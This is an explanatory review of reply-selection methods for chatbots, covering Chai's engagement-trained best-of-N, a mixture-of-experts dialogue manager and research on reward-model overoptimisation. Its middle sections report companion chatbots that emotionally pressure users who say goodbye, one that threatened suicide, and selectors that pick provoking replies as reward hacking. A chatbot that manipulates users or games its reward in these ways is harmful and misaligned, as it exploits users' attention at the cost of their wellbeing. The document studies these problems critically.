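Chow and colleagues tested the selectors in conversations of up to five turns with DialoGPT, a language model that played the user. On a scale from −1 to 1, the user's overall sentiment averaged −0.05 with the general language model alone, 0.03 with a transformer trained by the MIT team's KL-control method, and 0.12 with the best selector. DialoGPT also found the best selector's replies more predictable than the transformer's, which they took as a sign of fluency. But the sentiment classifier that scored the test had also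 supplied the reward, and DialoGPT served as both the user and the judge of fluency. They did not report how a selector without look-ahead performed.

Gupta, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management*, made that comparison. They trained the selectors on recorded conversations and had each of ten language models propose five replies, for 50 candidates per turn. One selector, which they called Bandit, considered only the expected sentiment of the user's next message. These are the average returns over 100 conversations with DialoGPT, for systems trained on Reddit or film dialogue:

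| Selector | Reddit | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Best immediate reply (Bandit) | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| Best standard offline method (IQL) | 4.25 | 1.47 |
| Uses the experts' candidates in training (SAIQL) | 4.65 | 2.61 |
| Estimates the value of following each expert (FtLE) | 4.59 | 3.51 |
| Plans which expert to use at each turn (MoE-VRL) | 4.46 | 3.62 |

The standard method did no better than choosing the best immediate reply, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have been planning at all. The selectors trained with the experts in mind had a large advantage on film dialogue. On Reddit their leads were small, and only the largest, 0.35, was about twice its standard error. The standard method probably trailed because it estimated future value from the replies in its recordings, which may differ from the candidates the experts would offer, while the other three took account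 of what the experts could say next.

Predicting the user's next message made a much larger difference on Reddit than planning did. All the selectors in the table used a small model that predicted this message and its sentiment. Without this model, the standard method relied only on its learned Q-values, and its return was 0.53 instead of 4.25. The scale of these figures is uncertain, since five rewards of at most 1 with the stated discount factor of 0.8 cannot add up to more than 3.36. Comparisons within the table still hold if the researchers scored every selector the same way.

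Eighty crowd workers gave about 600 ratings to saved conversations between the Reddit chatbots and the simulated user. They gave the highest fluency and sentiment ratings to the selector that estimates the value of following each expert, which scored 0.76 out of 1 for sentiment. The selector with the highest simulated return on Reddit scored 0.57 for sentiment, the lowest of the five trained with reinforcement learning. The workers did not rate Bandit, so their ratings don't show whether people would notice the benefit of looking ahead. Positive sentiment was also what the reward measured, and it doesn't guarantee a good conversation. In one conversation by the top-rated selector, the chatbot describes its commute as "an hour and 8.5 hours".

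### Planning with large language models

Large language models (LLMs) write much better candidates, but using them to simulate every possible continuation is slow. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) describes a system that uses an LLM only to propose candidate replies. The system represents the conversation as a point in an embedding space, and small models predict where each reply would move it and what reward would follow. It can then search several turns ahead without generating more text, which makes planning 70 times faster than conventional simulation. MILABOT's simulator reduced computation in a similar way, but with 60 abstract states.

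*From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested looking ahead more directly. Its system, DialRouter, chooses which of several LLMs will answer at each turn, before any of them has written a reply. The researchers turned real conversations into descriptions of simulated users, each with a checklist of what the user wanted. The reward at each turn is the increase in the number of completed items, counting partly completed items as half.

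They compared a greedy method, which tries each LLM and keeps the reply with the highest immediate reward, with a tree search that also simulates later turns. The success rate is the average share of the checklist completed, in percent:

| Method | Three Qwen models | Three Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 77.64 | 72.60 |
| Greedy choice | 83.94 | 79.70 |
| Tree search | 89.77 | 86.53 |

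Looking ahead improved on the greedy choice by about as much as the greedy choice had improved on the best single model. However, the search used the same simulated user and reward model as the test, so it could preview likely reactions in a way a deployed system can't. It also had many more chances to find replies that the reward model overrated.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the tree search's choices, so DialRouter itself doesn't need to search during a conversation. With the Qwen models, the small model reached 83.31 percent, compared with 79.77 percent when it learned from greedy choices instead. The 3.5-point difference is a fairer estimate of what planning contributes, because neither version could preview the user's reactions during the test. However, the scores still came from the reward model that had guided the search, and the test involved no human users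 or judges.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes deploying an LLM to users in an A/B test, learning a Q-function from the conversations, and retraining the LLM with the Q-function's values as rewards for single replies. The developers then deploy the retrained LLM in another A/B test and repeat the process, tracking outcomes such as the number of purchases. Each round provides evidence from users that simulated conversations lack. But the Q-function can only learn about the kinds of replies that users receive, so developers may need to vary them deliberately, for example by randomly changing the LLM's tone, use of emojis or reply length.

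## Chai: choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai is an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company behind it chose replies with best-of-N. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, wrote four candidates, and a much smaller reward model picked the one it rated most likely to keep the user engaged. The selector didn't plan ahead, but the company tested it on far larger groups of users than MILABOT's developers used.

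The researchers built the reward model from GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, and trained it on what users did after each reply. They compared several ways of turning that behaviour into a label, and the one that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back.

### Three labels from users' behaviour

The training data came from a set of 50 million chatbot replies, each stored with the preceding conversation and a record of what the user did next. A label y is 1 if a reply counts as engaging and 0 if it doesn't. The first kind of label depends on whether the conversation continues:

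y = 1 if the user sends at least K more messages, and y = 0 otherwise.

If the chatbot sent ten replies and K is 2, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. (The printed formula puts one reply in both classes, but the accompanying text gives this rule.) This rule treats the last replies as the reason the conversation ended, even if the user had to leave. Chai also limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, so some conversations stopped because users reached the limit.

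The second label sets y to 0 if the user pressed a button asking for a different reply and 1 if not, so it applies to one particular reply. The third sets y to 1 if the user's star rating for a reply reaches a chosen threshold. The app requested ratings for 5 percent of replies, and users gave the maximum of four stars 84 percent of the time, which left few examples of bad replies.

The reward model's score for a candidate is the estimated probability that y is 1, given the recent conversation.

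### What made conversations longer

In most of the tests, the team randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a selector and tracked them for twelve hours. The main outcome was average conversation length. A few conversations ran to thousands of messages and would have dominated this average, so the team left out any with more than 100. This makes the average more stable, but if a selector extends a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation is left out and the measured average falls.

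| What the team changed | Effect on conversation length |
|---|---|
| Added a selector trained on 24 million replies | about +50% |
| Added a selector with 124 million parameters | +28.0% |
| Added a selector with 1.5 billion parameters | +32.8% |
| Drew 8 candidates instead of 4 | +6.9% |
| Drew 16 candidates instead of 4 | +13.6% |
| Delayed replies by one second | −3.0% |
| Delayed replies by two seconds | −6.1% |

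Training the reward model on ten times as much data added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5.0 points for ten times as many parameters. However, about 14 points of the 50 percent gain came from giving the reward model more of the conversation as input.

More candidates also helped, although adding them can make the choice worse by giving the selector more chances to find a reply it scores too highly. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the computation needed to generate them, and the delay tests showed that slow replies shorten conversations. The team kept four candidates as a compromise.

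The choice of training label had a large effect on conversation length. With 12 million training examples, the selector trained on continuation made conversations 51 percent longer, and the one trained on retries made them 21 percent longer. Selectors trained to predict ratings of at least two or at least three stars made them 9 to 10 percent longer, while the one trained to predict four stars made them only 1.2 percent longer, which was within its margin of error. Irvine and colleagues infer that avoiding poor replies matters more than finding top-rated ones.

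The paper looks like an unfinished draft. It has an "X" where the margin of error for 16 candidates and the gain from raising K from 1 to 2 should be, and it still contains a note reminding the researchers to explain one result. The abstract says that the method lengthens conversations by up to 70 percent, but the largest gain reported for a selector alone is 51 percent. The same reward model lengthened conversations by 28 percent in one test and 37 percent in another.

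### Longer chats and returning users

The most informative experiment lasted thirty days. The team assigned new users to one of three selectors or to the chatbot without one, and measured retention, the share of users who were chatting on a given day after their first conversation. These are the changes relative to having no selector:

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retries | Retention on day 30 |
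|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates. If 10 percent of users without a selector were still active on day 30, a gain of 30.3 percent would bring the share to about 13 percent. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The no-retry selector's lead of 12.6 points over the continuation selector is about twice the combined error of the two figures. The further 5.6-point gain from using both labels is smaller than the combined error, so adding the continuation label may not have improved retention.

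Irvine and colleagues designed their labels to resemble the outcomes they wanted. This worked for conversation length, since the continuation selector produced the longest conversations. It didn't work for retries, which the continuation selector reduced at least as much as the selector trained to avoid them. None of the labels directly resembles retention, and the continuation selector did worst on that measure.

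The team normally screened selectors by conversation length. Retention takes weeks to measure, so they planned to measure it only for a selector that had lengthened conversations more than the previous best. Under that rule, they would not have measured retention for the no-retry selector, even though its retention gain was roughly double the continuation selector's.

One possible explanation is that users retry a reply because they dislike it, but may end a conversation for reasons that have little to do with the last reply. Another is that some replies, such as cliffhangers, prompt one more message without giving the user a reason to come back the next day. The researchers did not report what kinds of replies each selector tended to choose, so their results can't separate these explanations.

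### What an action value would add

Chai's selector predicts a label for one reply and sends the best candidate, which is less than full reinforcement learning. An action value would cover the rest of the conversation. If each further message from the user earns a reward of 1, the action value of a reply is

Q = P₁ + γP₂ + γ²P₃ + …,

where P₁ is the probability that the user sends at least one more message, P₂ the probability of at least two, and so on. With K = 1, the continuation label estimates P₁ alone, which equals the action value when the discount factor γ is zero. With K = 2, it estimates P₂ alone.

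Suppose the probabilities that a user sends a first, second and third further message are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.4 after a cliffhanger, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 after a thoughtful question. A selector with K = 1 sends the cliffhanger, and one with K = 2 sends the question. The question also has the higher action value with γ = 0.5, counting only these three messages: 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.175 = 1.475, compared with 0.95 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.3 for the cliffhanger. Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 worked better than K = 1, but larger values brought no further gain.

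Chai's labels also reflect how the system behaved when the team collected them, and the new selector may handle later turns differently. The researchers planned to alternately retrain the reward model and the chatbot on new conversations, so that the labels would better reflect the current system's behavior.

Predicting several messages ahead is difficult. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies from Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. Their model was 68 percent accurate at predicting whether a user would reply at all, but at most 59 percent accurate at predicting whether the user would send several more messages, which they considered too low to be useful for choosing replies.

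Even an accurate action value based on message count would favour long conversations, whether or not users came back. To optimise for retention, the system would need a reward when users return on a later day.

### Choosing a model at random

Chai also tried choosing between language models at random instead of with a selector. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined three chatbots with 6 to 13 billion parameters. At each turn, the system picked one, with equal chances, to write the reply. Each model received the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, so it could build on them. Each model still used a reward model to choose among its own candidate replies.

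In A/B tests on Chai, users spent more time with the blend than with any of its three components or with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion parameters. The blend needed about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's computation per reply. The paper gives no margins of error, and it reports the group size as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another. The systems also differed in more than size, since the team had fine-tuned the small models for conversation and given them reward models, but used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service.

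The random mixture of models beat its best single model on engagement. If each reply affected engagement independently, the mixture would fall between its best and worst models. The gain therefore probably came from the combination of replies, perhaps because users enjoyed the variety. A selector that scores each reply separately could miss this benefit, or even remove it by nearly always choosing the same model.

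Random choice did badly in MILABOT's simulator, where many candidate replies made little sense. It is much safer when every model usually writes an acceptable reply. Lu and colleagues suggest replacing random choice with a classifier that predicts which model will write the most engaging reply, which would also make it safe to add weaker models. They did not compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether the classifier would keep the benefit of mixing models.

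### Is engagement the goal?

Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so its developers should optimise for engagement. People who enjoy a conversation tend to continue it and come back, and measuring this behaviour is cheaper than paying judges for their opinions. Developers also can't check a reply against a correct answer, as they could for a factual question. On this view, retention measures success much as it does for a television series.

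The argument is stronger for retention than for conversation length, because returning on another day is a new decision, while staying for one more message may only be a response to the last one. Longer conversations also cost the company more. When the companion app Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) pointed to computing costs that rise with every conversation. Chai has since described its work as "optimizing for user retention" in *AI Post Training*.

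People can keep talking, or keep coming back, without being glad they did. The Chai experiments didn't measure users' wellbeing or whether users thought their time was well spent. The researchers defined the share of high star ratings as a way to evaluate chatbots, but didn't report whether any selector raised it.

### When the user says goodbye

Farewells are a good test because the user has just said they want to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two coders judged whether the chatbot's answer used emotional pressure to keep the user there, for instance by expressing hurt or hinting at something the user would miss. The share of answers that did was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5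 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app, had none.

The researchers then tested such answers on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six answers. They could then leave or keep talking. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

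| Chatbot's answer to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a written action | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |

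All five tactics prolonged the conversation. People stayed because they were curious or wanted to object, and many answered out of politeness; enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people kept writing, 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave. With K = 1, the continuation label would count it as a success if a user replied "You can't stop me" and as a failure if a user didn't reply after a friendly goodbye.

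Tracking retention would expose some of these tactics, but perhaps not the most effective one. The clingy and coercive answers made people more inclined to quit, while "one more thing" had no detectable effect on their intentions. A company that tracked both conversation length and retention might therefore see only benefits from using it. But people were reacting to a single imagined exchange, and they might tire of the trick if an app used it every day.

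The audit doesn't show that selecting for engagement caused the manipulative answers. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they came from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. Chai had published a method that rewards continued conversation, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative answers among the five apps that gave any. The audit also took place about two years after the Chai experiments, and the selector may have changed by then.

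Pang and colleagues tested selection more directly. They drew 20 candidates from BlenderBot and chose the one most likely to get any reply from the user, much as Chai's selector does with K = 1. Human judges did not prefer the selected replies to the chatbot's usual ones. In a sample of 200, a language model classed 24.5 percent of the selected replies as controversial, up from 17 percent of the usual ones, and 12.5 percent as unfriendly, up from 9 percent. The researchers suggest that the selector was finding replies that provoked people into answering. When they selected instead for joyful replies of at least five words, judges preferred the results and the controversial share fell to 8.5 percent. Selecting for any reply raised the selector's score but not judged quality, as one would expect from reward hacking, though the samples are small and no users talked to the resulting chatbots.

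### Coming back without benefiting

Retention can also rise without users benefiting. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it either seek a personal relationship or avoid one. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, these versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship.

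The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health compared with the others. The trial supports a limited form of the objection, that people can want to return to something that no longer pleases them as much and doesn't improve their wellbeing. It did not test a selector trained on engagement, and participants held their conversations on a set schedule.

Other evidence is mixed. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants described chatbots that ended every message with a question or pleaded for reassurance, and one described a character that threatened suicide when the user tried to leave. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and no participant named Chai as their app. By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving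 Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games were found to be more habit-forming.

Chai could have used its thirty-day experiment to examine whether the selector that brought the most users back also left them most satisfied. It had already assigned users to selectors at random, so it could have given each group a short survey, including people who had stopped using the app.

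## What happens as the selector is given more candidates

Chai stopped at four candidates to save computation. A larger pool also gives the selector more chances to find a reply that the reward model badly overrates. Finding the pool size at which this risk outweighs the benefit of more candidates takes many human judgements of true quality, which are expensive to collect. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a second reward model in place of people.

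### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the truth. A GPT-3 language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote replies to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy then chose the reply it scored highest among N new candidates, and the gold model scored that choice. They rescaled the gold scores so that the language model's ordinary replies average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

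In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, it picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored almost four times as high as the sponge on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000 candidates, it picked a remark about potholes, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge.

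The gold model therefore makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far the proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's under selection, which may differ from how far the selected replies diverge from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out a further source of overoptimisation, which is any mismatch between the labels and people's real intentions.

Single questions like the riddle give erratic results. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly with N and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

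### How far selection moves the replies

Gao and colleagues describe these curves in terms of the KL divergence between the selected replies and the language model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of candidates:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula can be derived by ranking every reply the language model could write by its proxy score, with u as the share of replies that score lower than a given one. Best-of-N makes that reply N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. With four candidates, a reply at the top becomes four times as likely, and one in the middle becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the replies the system sends. Log u averages −1/N over those replies, which gives the formula.

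The divergence is 0.64 with four candidates, 1.84 with 16 and about 10 with 60,000. Beyond the first few candidates, each doubling adds a little less than 0.7, so a much larger divergence requires an enormous number of candidates.

The formula is exact only if two candidates never tie, which Khalaf and colleagues also assume. If the language model often writes the same reply twice, the formula gives an upper bound. Suppose the model has just two replies and writes each half the time. Selection can at most send the better one every time, a divergence of 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 for 16 candidates. The bound holds in general because ties can be broken by attaching a random number to each candidate. The formula is then exact for the reply and its number together, and ignoring the number cannot increase the divergence.

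Short conversational replies such as "ok" often repeat word for word, though long ones rarely do. The formula also applies only when all candidates come independently from one model, which rules out an ensemble like MILABOT's.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-N follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

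The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down again. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and returns to zero at d = α/β. (One of their captions gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the position of the peak.)

The best N depends heavily on α and β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 candidates. The gain there is one standard deviation, and it falls to zero at about 24 million candidates. If another reward model has a β twice as large, quality peaks at about six candidates with half the gain, and using 147 candidates gives no gain at all.

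Gao and colleagues fitted the formula using at most 1,000 candidates, and its predictions remained accurate when they tested up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d). It used much more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same quality, but its peak quality was higher. The curves looked more alike when the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality.

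Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote better replies before selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, so using the larger model did not make it safe to optimise the weak proxy any harder.

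### More labels allow harder selection

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) and tested it with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the prompts are the opening messages of real chats on a site where people compare chatbots. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, let each proxy choose among up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the highest gold score its choices reached at any N.

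This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, though plain log M explained almost as much, at 99.0 percent. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. Under the square-root formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds about 88 percent as much quality as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

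The theory behind the formula also explains why d is a natural scale. If true quality follows a bell curve, no selection method with a given KL divergence can raise average quality by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations. For 16 candidates the limit is 1.92, and a selector that chose by true quality would achieve 1.77. The labels impose a second limit, because comparisons provide information about only so many replies. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence should grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-N, ten times as many labels would then justify up to ten times as many candidates. Their rule gives only a rate of growth, so an operator would still have to find the right N by experiment for at least one amount of data.

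### When selection disappoints and when it harms

Two kinds of error in the reward model have different effects. Suppose first that proxy score and true quality jointly follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.4. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then has a proxy score 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, on average, but its true quality is only 0.4 × 1.77 = 0.71 standard deviations above the mean. More than half of the apparent gain is chance error in the proxy score. Still, adding candidates always raises the expected true quality of the selected reply.

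Now suppose that 2 percent of candidates are worthless replies that the reward model scores above everything else. The selector sends one whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N. The last column of the table gives the average true quality if the worthless replies are two standard deviations below average and the other 98 percent behave as in the first example.

| Candidates | KL divergence | Proxy gain, bell curves only | True gain, bell curves only | Chance of sending a worthless reply | True quality, both kinds of error |
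|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 8% | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 28% | −0.04 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.94 | 73% | −1.19 |

With both kinds of error, quality peaks at five candidates, and by 16 users are no better off than with no selector. The damage also accumulates over the turns of a conversation. If turns are independent, the chance of at least one worthless reply in a ten-turn chat is 18 percent without selection, 55 percent with four candidates and 96 percent with 16.

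An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem. Given random pairs of replies, the reward model in the first example picks the better one 63 percent of the time. Adding the worthless replies lowers this only to 61 percent because few random pairs include one, whereas best-of-N selects for those replies.

The harm from adding candidates therefore depends on the replies with the highest proxy scores. When an operator with 16 candidates adds another, the selector becomes more likely to choose a reply in the top 6 percent of proxy scores and less likely to choose any other. This helps if the replies in that top group are better, on average, than those they displace. They always are in the bell-curve example, but not in the example with worthless replies, which make up a third of the top 6 percent.

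Gao and colleagues explain their curves with a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which has four types:

- Regressional: the score contains random noise, which Gao and colleagues link to the slower initial rise of the gold score.
- Extremal: the score stops tracking quality among unusual replies, which they link to β and the eventual fall.
- Causal: the score rewards something that merely accompanies quality. Informative answers tend to be long, but choosing long answers need not make them more informative.
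- Adversarial: the system being optimised deliberately manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward errors that are unrelated to quality but have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose most replies score around 1 and one scores 20. If errors have heavy tails and quality does not, the high score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent reply with a moderate error. As the selector chooses from more candidates, the average quality of the chosen replies therefore falls back to that of the base model.

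By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that harder selection can raise quality without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and if better replies always exist. The bell-curve example is one such case.

Heavy tails also undermine limits on KL divergence. A chatbot that sends a vastly overrated reply once in a thousand turns can earn a very high average proxy reward while barely diverging from its base model. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

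They found little sign of such tails in practice. The scores that Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, gave to 16,000 chatbot replies roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Sending the best result in 1 percent of turns would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

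Light-tailed, independent errors would not cause the fall in Gao's curves. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make replies worse. Such dependence can do harm even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one case they describe, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad replies perfectly, but for replies within one standard deviation of the average it makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. Replies that score 2 then have an average true quality of 0.88, because many of them have a true quality of 2. The average falls to 0.29 for replies that score 4, because nearly all of them are mediocre replies with large positive errors.

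### Choosing the number of candidates

The simplest defence is to stop at the right N. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as N grows, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so an operator who finds a peak need not look for a higher one at larger N. They state it for any true reward, which is too general, because a reward model that ranked good and bad replies in alternating bands could make quality fall, rise and fall again. The theorem does hold if true quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, which reasonably describes a reward model that works well except at the highest scores.

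The HedgeTune algorithm looks for the number of candidates, N, at which the true score peaks. It uses a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores to calculate the N at which replies becoming more likely to be chosen are, on average, no better than those becoming less likely. Operators can get the true scores from a stronger but slower judge, and need to do so only once.

The quality of the sample matters more than the arithmetic. If 2 percent of replies are worthless, a random sample of 100 will miss them all 13 percent of the time, and rarer faults would need far larger samples. Collecting extra judgements of the highest-scoring replies would be more efficient, because the selector picks from those. For a social chatbot, deciding what to collect is harder, because nobody has a true score for a good conversation. An A/B test of several values of N would still need an outcome to compare.

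### Staying close to the base model

Operators can also keep a large pool and choose from it less greedily. Soft best-of-N samples a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them. MILABOT's selector sampled replies this way during REINFORCE training.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 replies to a single prompt, using a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among its highest scores, where they made higher proxy scores go with lower true reward. When this fault affected the top 5 percent, well-tuned soft selection earned about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. They also trained small proxies on instruction data labeled by a gold model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning either N or the temperature avoided the decline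 in the runs that had one. In runs where the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, the best setting was to ignore the proxy altogether. The researchers had gold scores for every reply, which made tuning much easier than it would be for a deployed chatbot.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much damage an imperfect reward model can do in the worst case. Best-of-N makes no reply more than N times as likely. So if the reward model's squared error averages ε² over ordinary replies, it can average up to N·ε² over selected ones, and the typical error can grow to √N·ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.1 could become 0.4 with 16 candidates and 0.8 with 64. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow at about this rate in some cases. But with too few candidates, the pool may contain no good reply. In their analysis,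 halving the reward model's error justifies about 1.6 times as many candidates.

Best-of-N uses a single number both to find good replies and to limit the damage from errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It multiplies the probability of each reply by

max(0, (score − threshold)/β),

with the threshold set so that the probabilities add up to one. Replies below the threshold have no chance, and above it the odds rise in a straight line instead of exponentially, so one absurdly high score has limited influence. The setting β controls how cautious the system is, while N affects only how accurately it carries out the rule. Quality may still dip as N grows, but for a given β it has a guaranteed floor.

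They compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a small language model called Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidates per problem. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the language model without selection, with margins of about 1:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
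| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The method clearly helped with the weakest reward model, mostly by preventing harm. With the two strongest, ordinary best-of-N did as well even with thousands of candidates. A better reward model improved accuracy far more than a better selection rule did. On two other tests, with harder mathematics and exam questions, many of the differences were too small to be significant. Huang and colleagues also tuned β for the comparison but fixed N at its maximum, which favours their method.

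They suspect that the tests understate its advantage, because an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does nearly as well as possible in that case. The advantage might be larger in conversation, where quality has many grades, but these tests did not measure that.

### Combining several reward models

In an ensemble, several reward models score each candidate, and the selector uses the average or the lowest score. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If five reward models each have a correlation of 0.4 with true quality, as in the bell-curve example, and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.70. The true gain from best-of-16 then rises from 0.71 to 1.23 standard deviations. If each model also overrates its own random 2 percent of replies, using the lowest score removes nearly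 all of this overrating, because a reply would stay overrated only if all five models overrated it.

But reward models trained on the same labels tend to share mistakes. If all five overrate the same worthless replies, a selector with 16 candidates still sends one of those replies 28 percent of the time. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Averaging five models trained on the same kind of noisy ratings did not fix MILABOT's learned reward.

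### Penalising unfamiliar replies

Another way to find overrated replies is to look for ones unlike those the reward model normally sees. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small neural network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of a reply. The training replies are ordinary ones from the language model, without labels. The predictor's error is therefore small for familiar replies and larger for strange ones, and the selector subtracts it from the score:

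adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues criticise InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it holds back all unusual replies together, including good ones. Their penalty applies to each reply separately, and computing it costs about as much as computing the reward.

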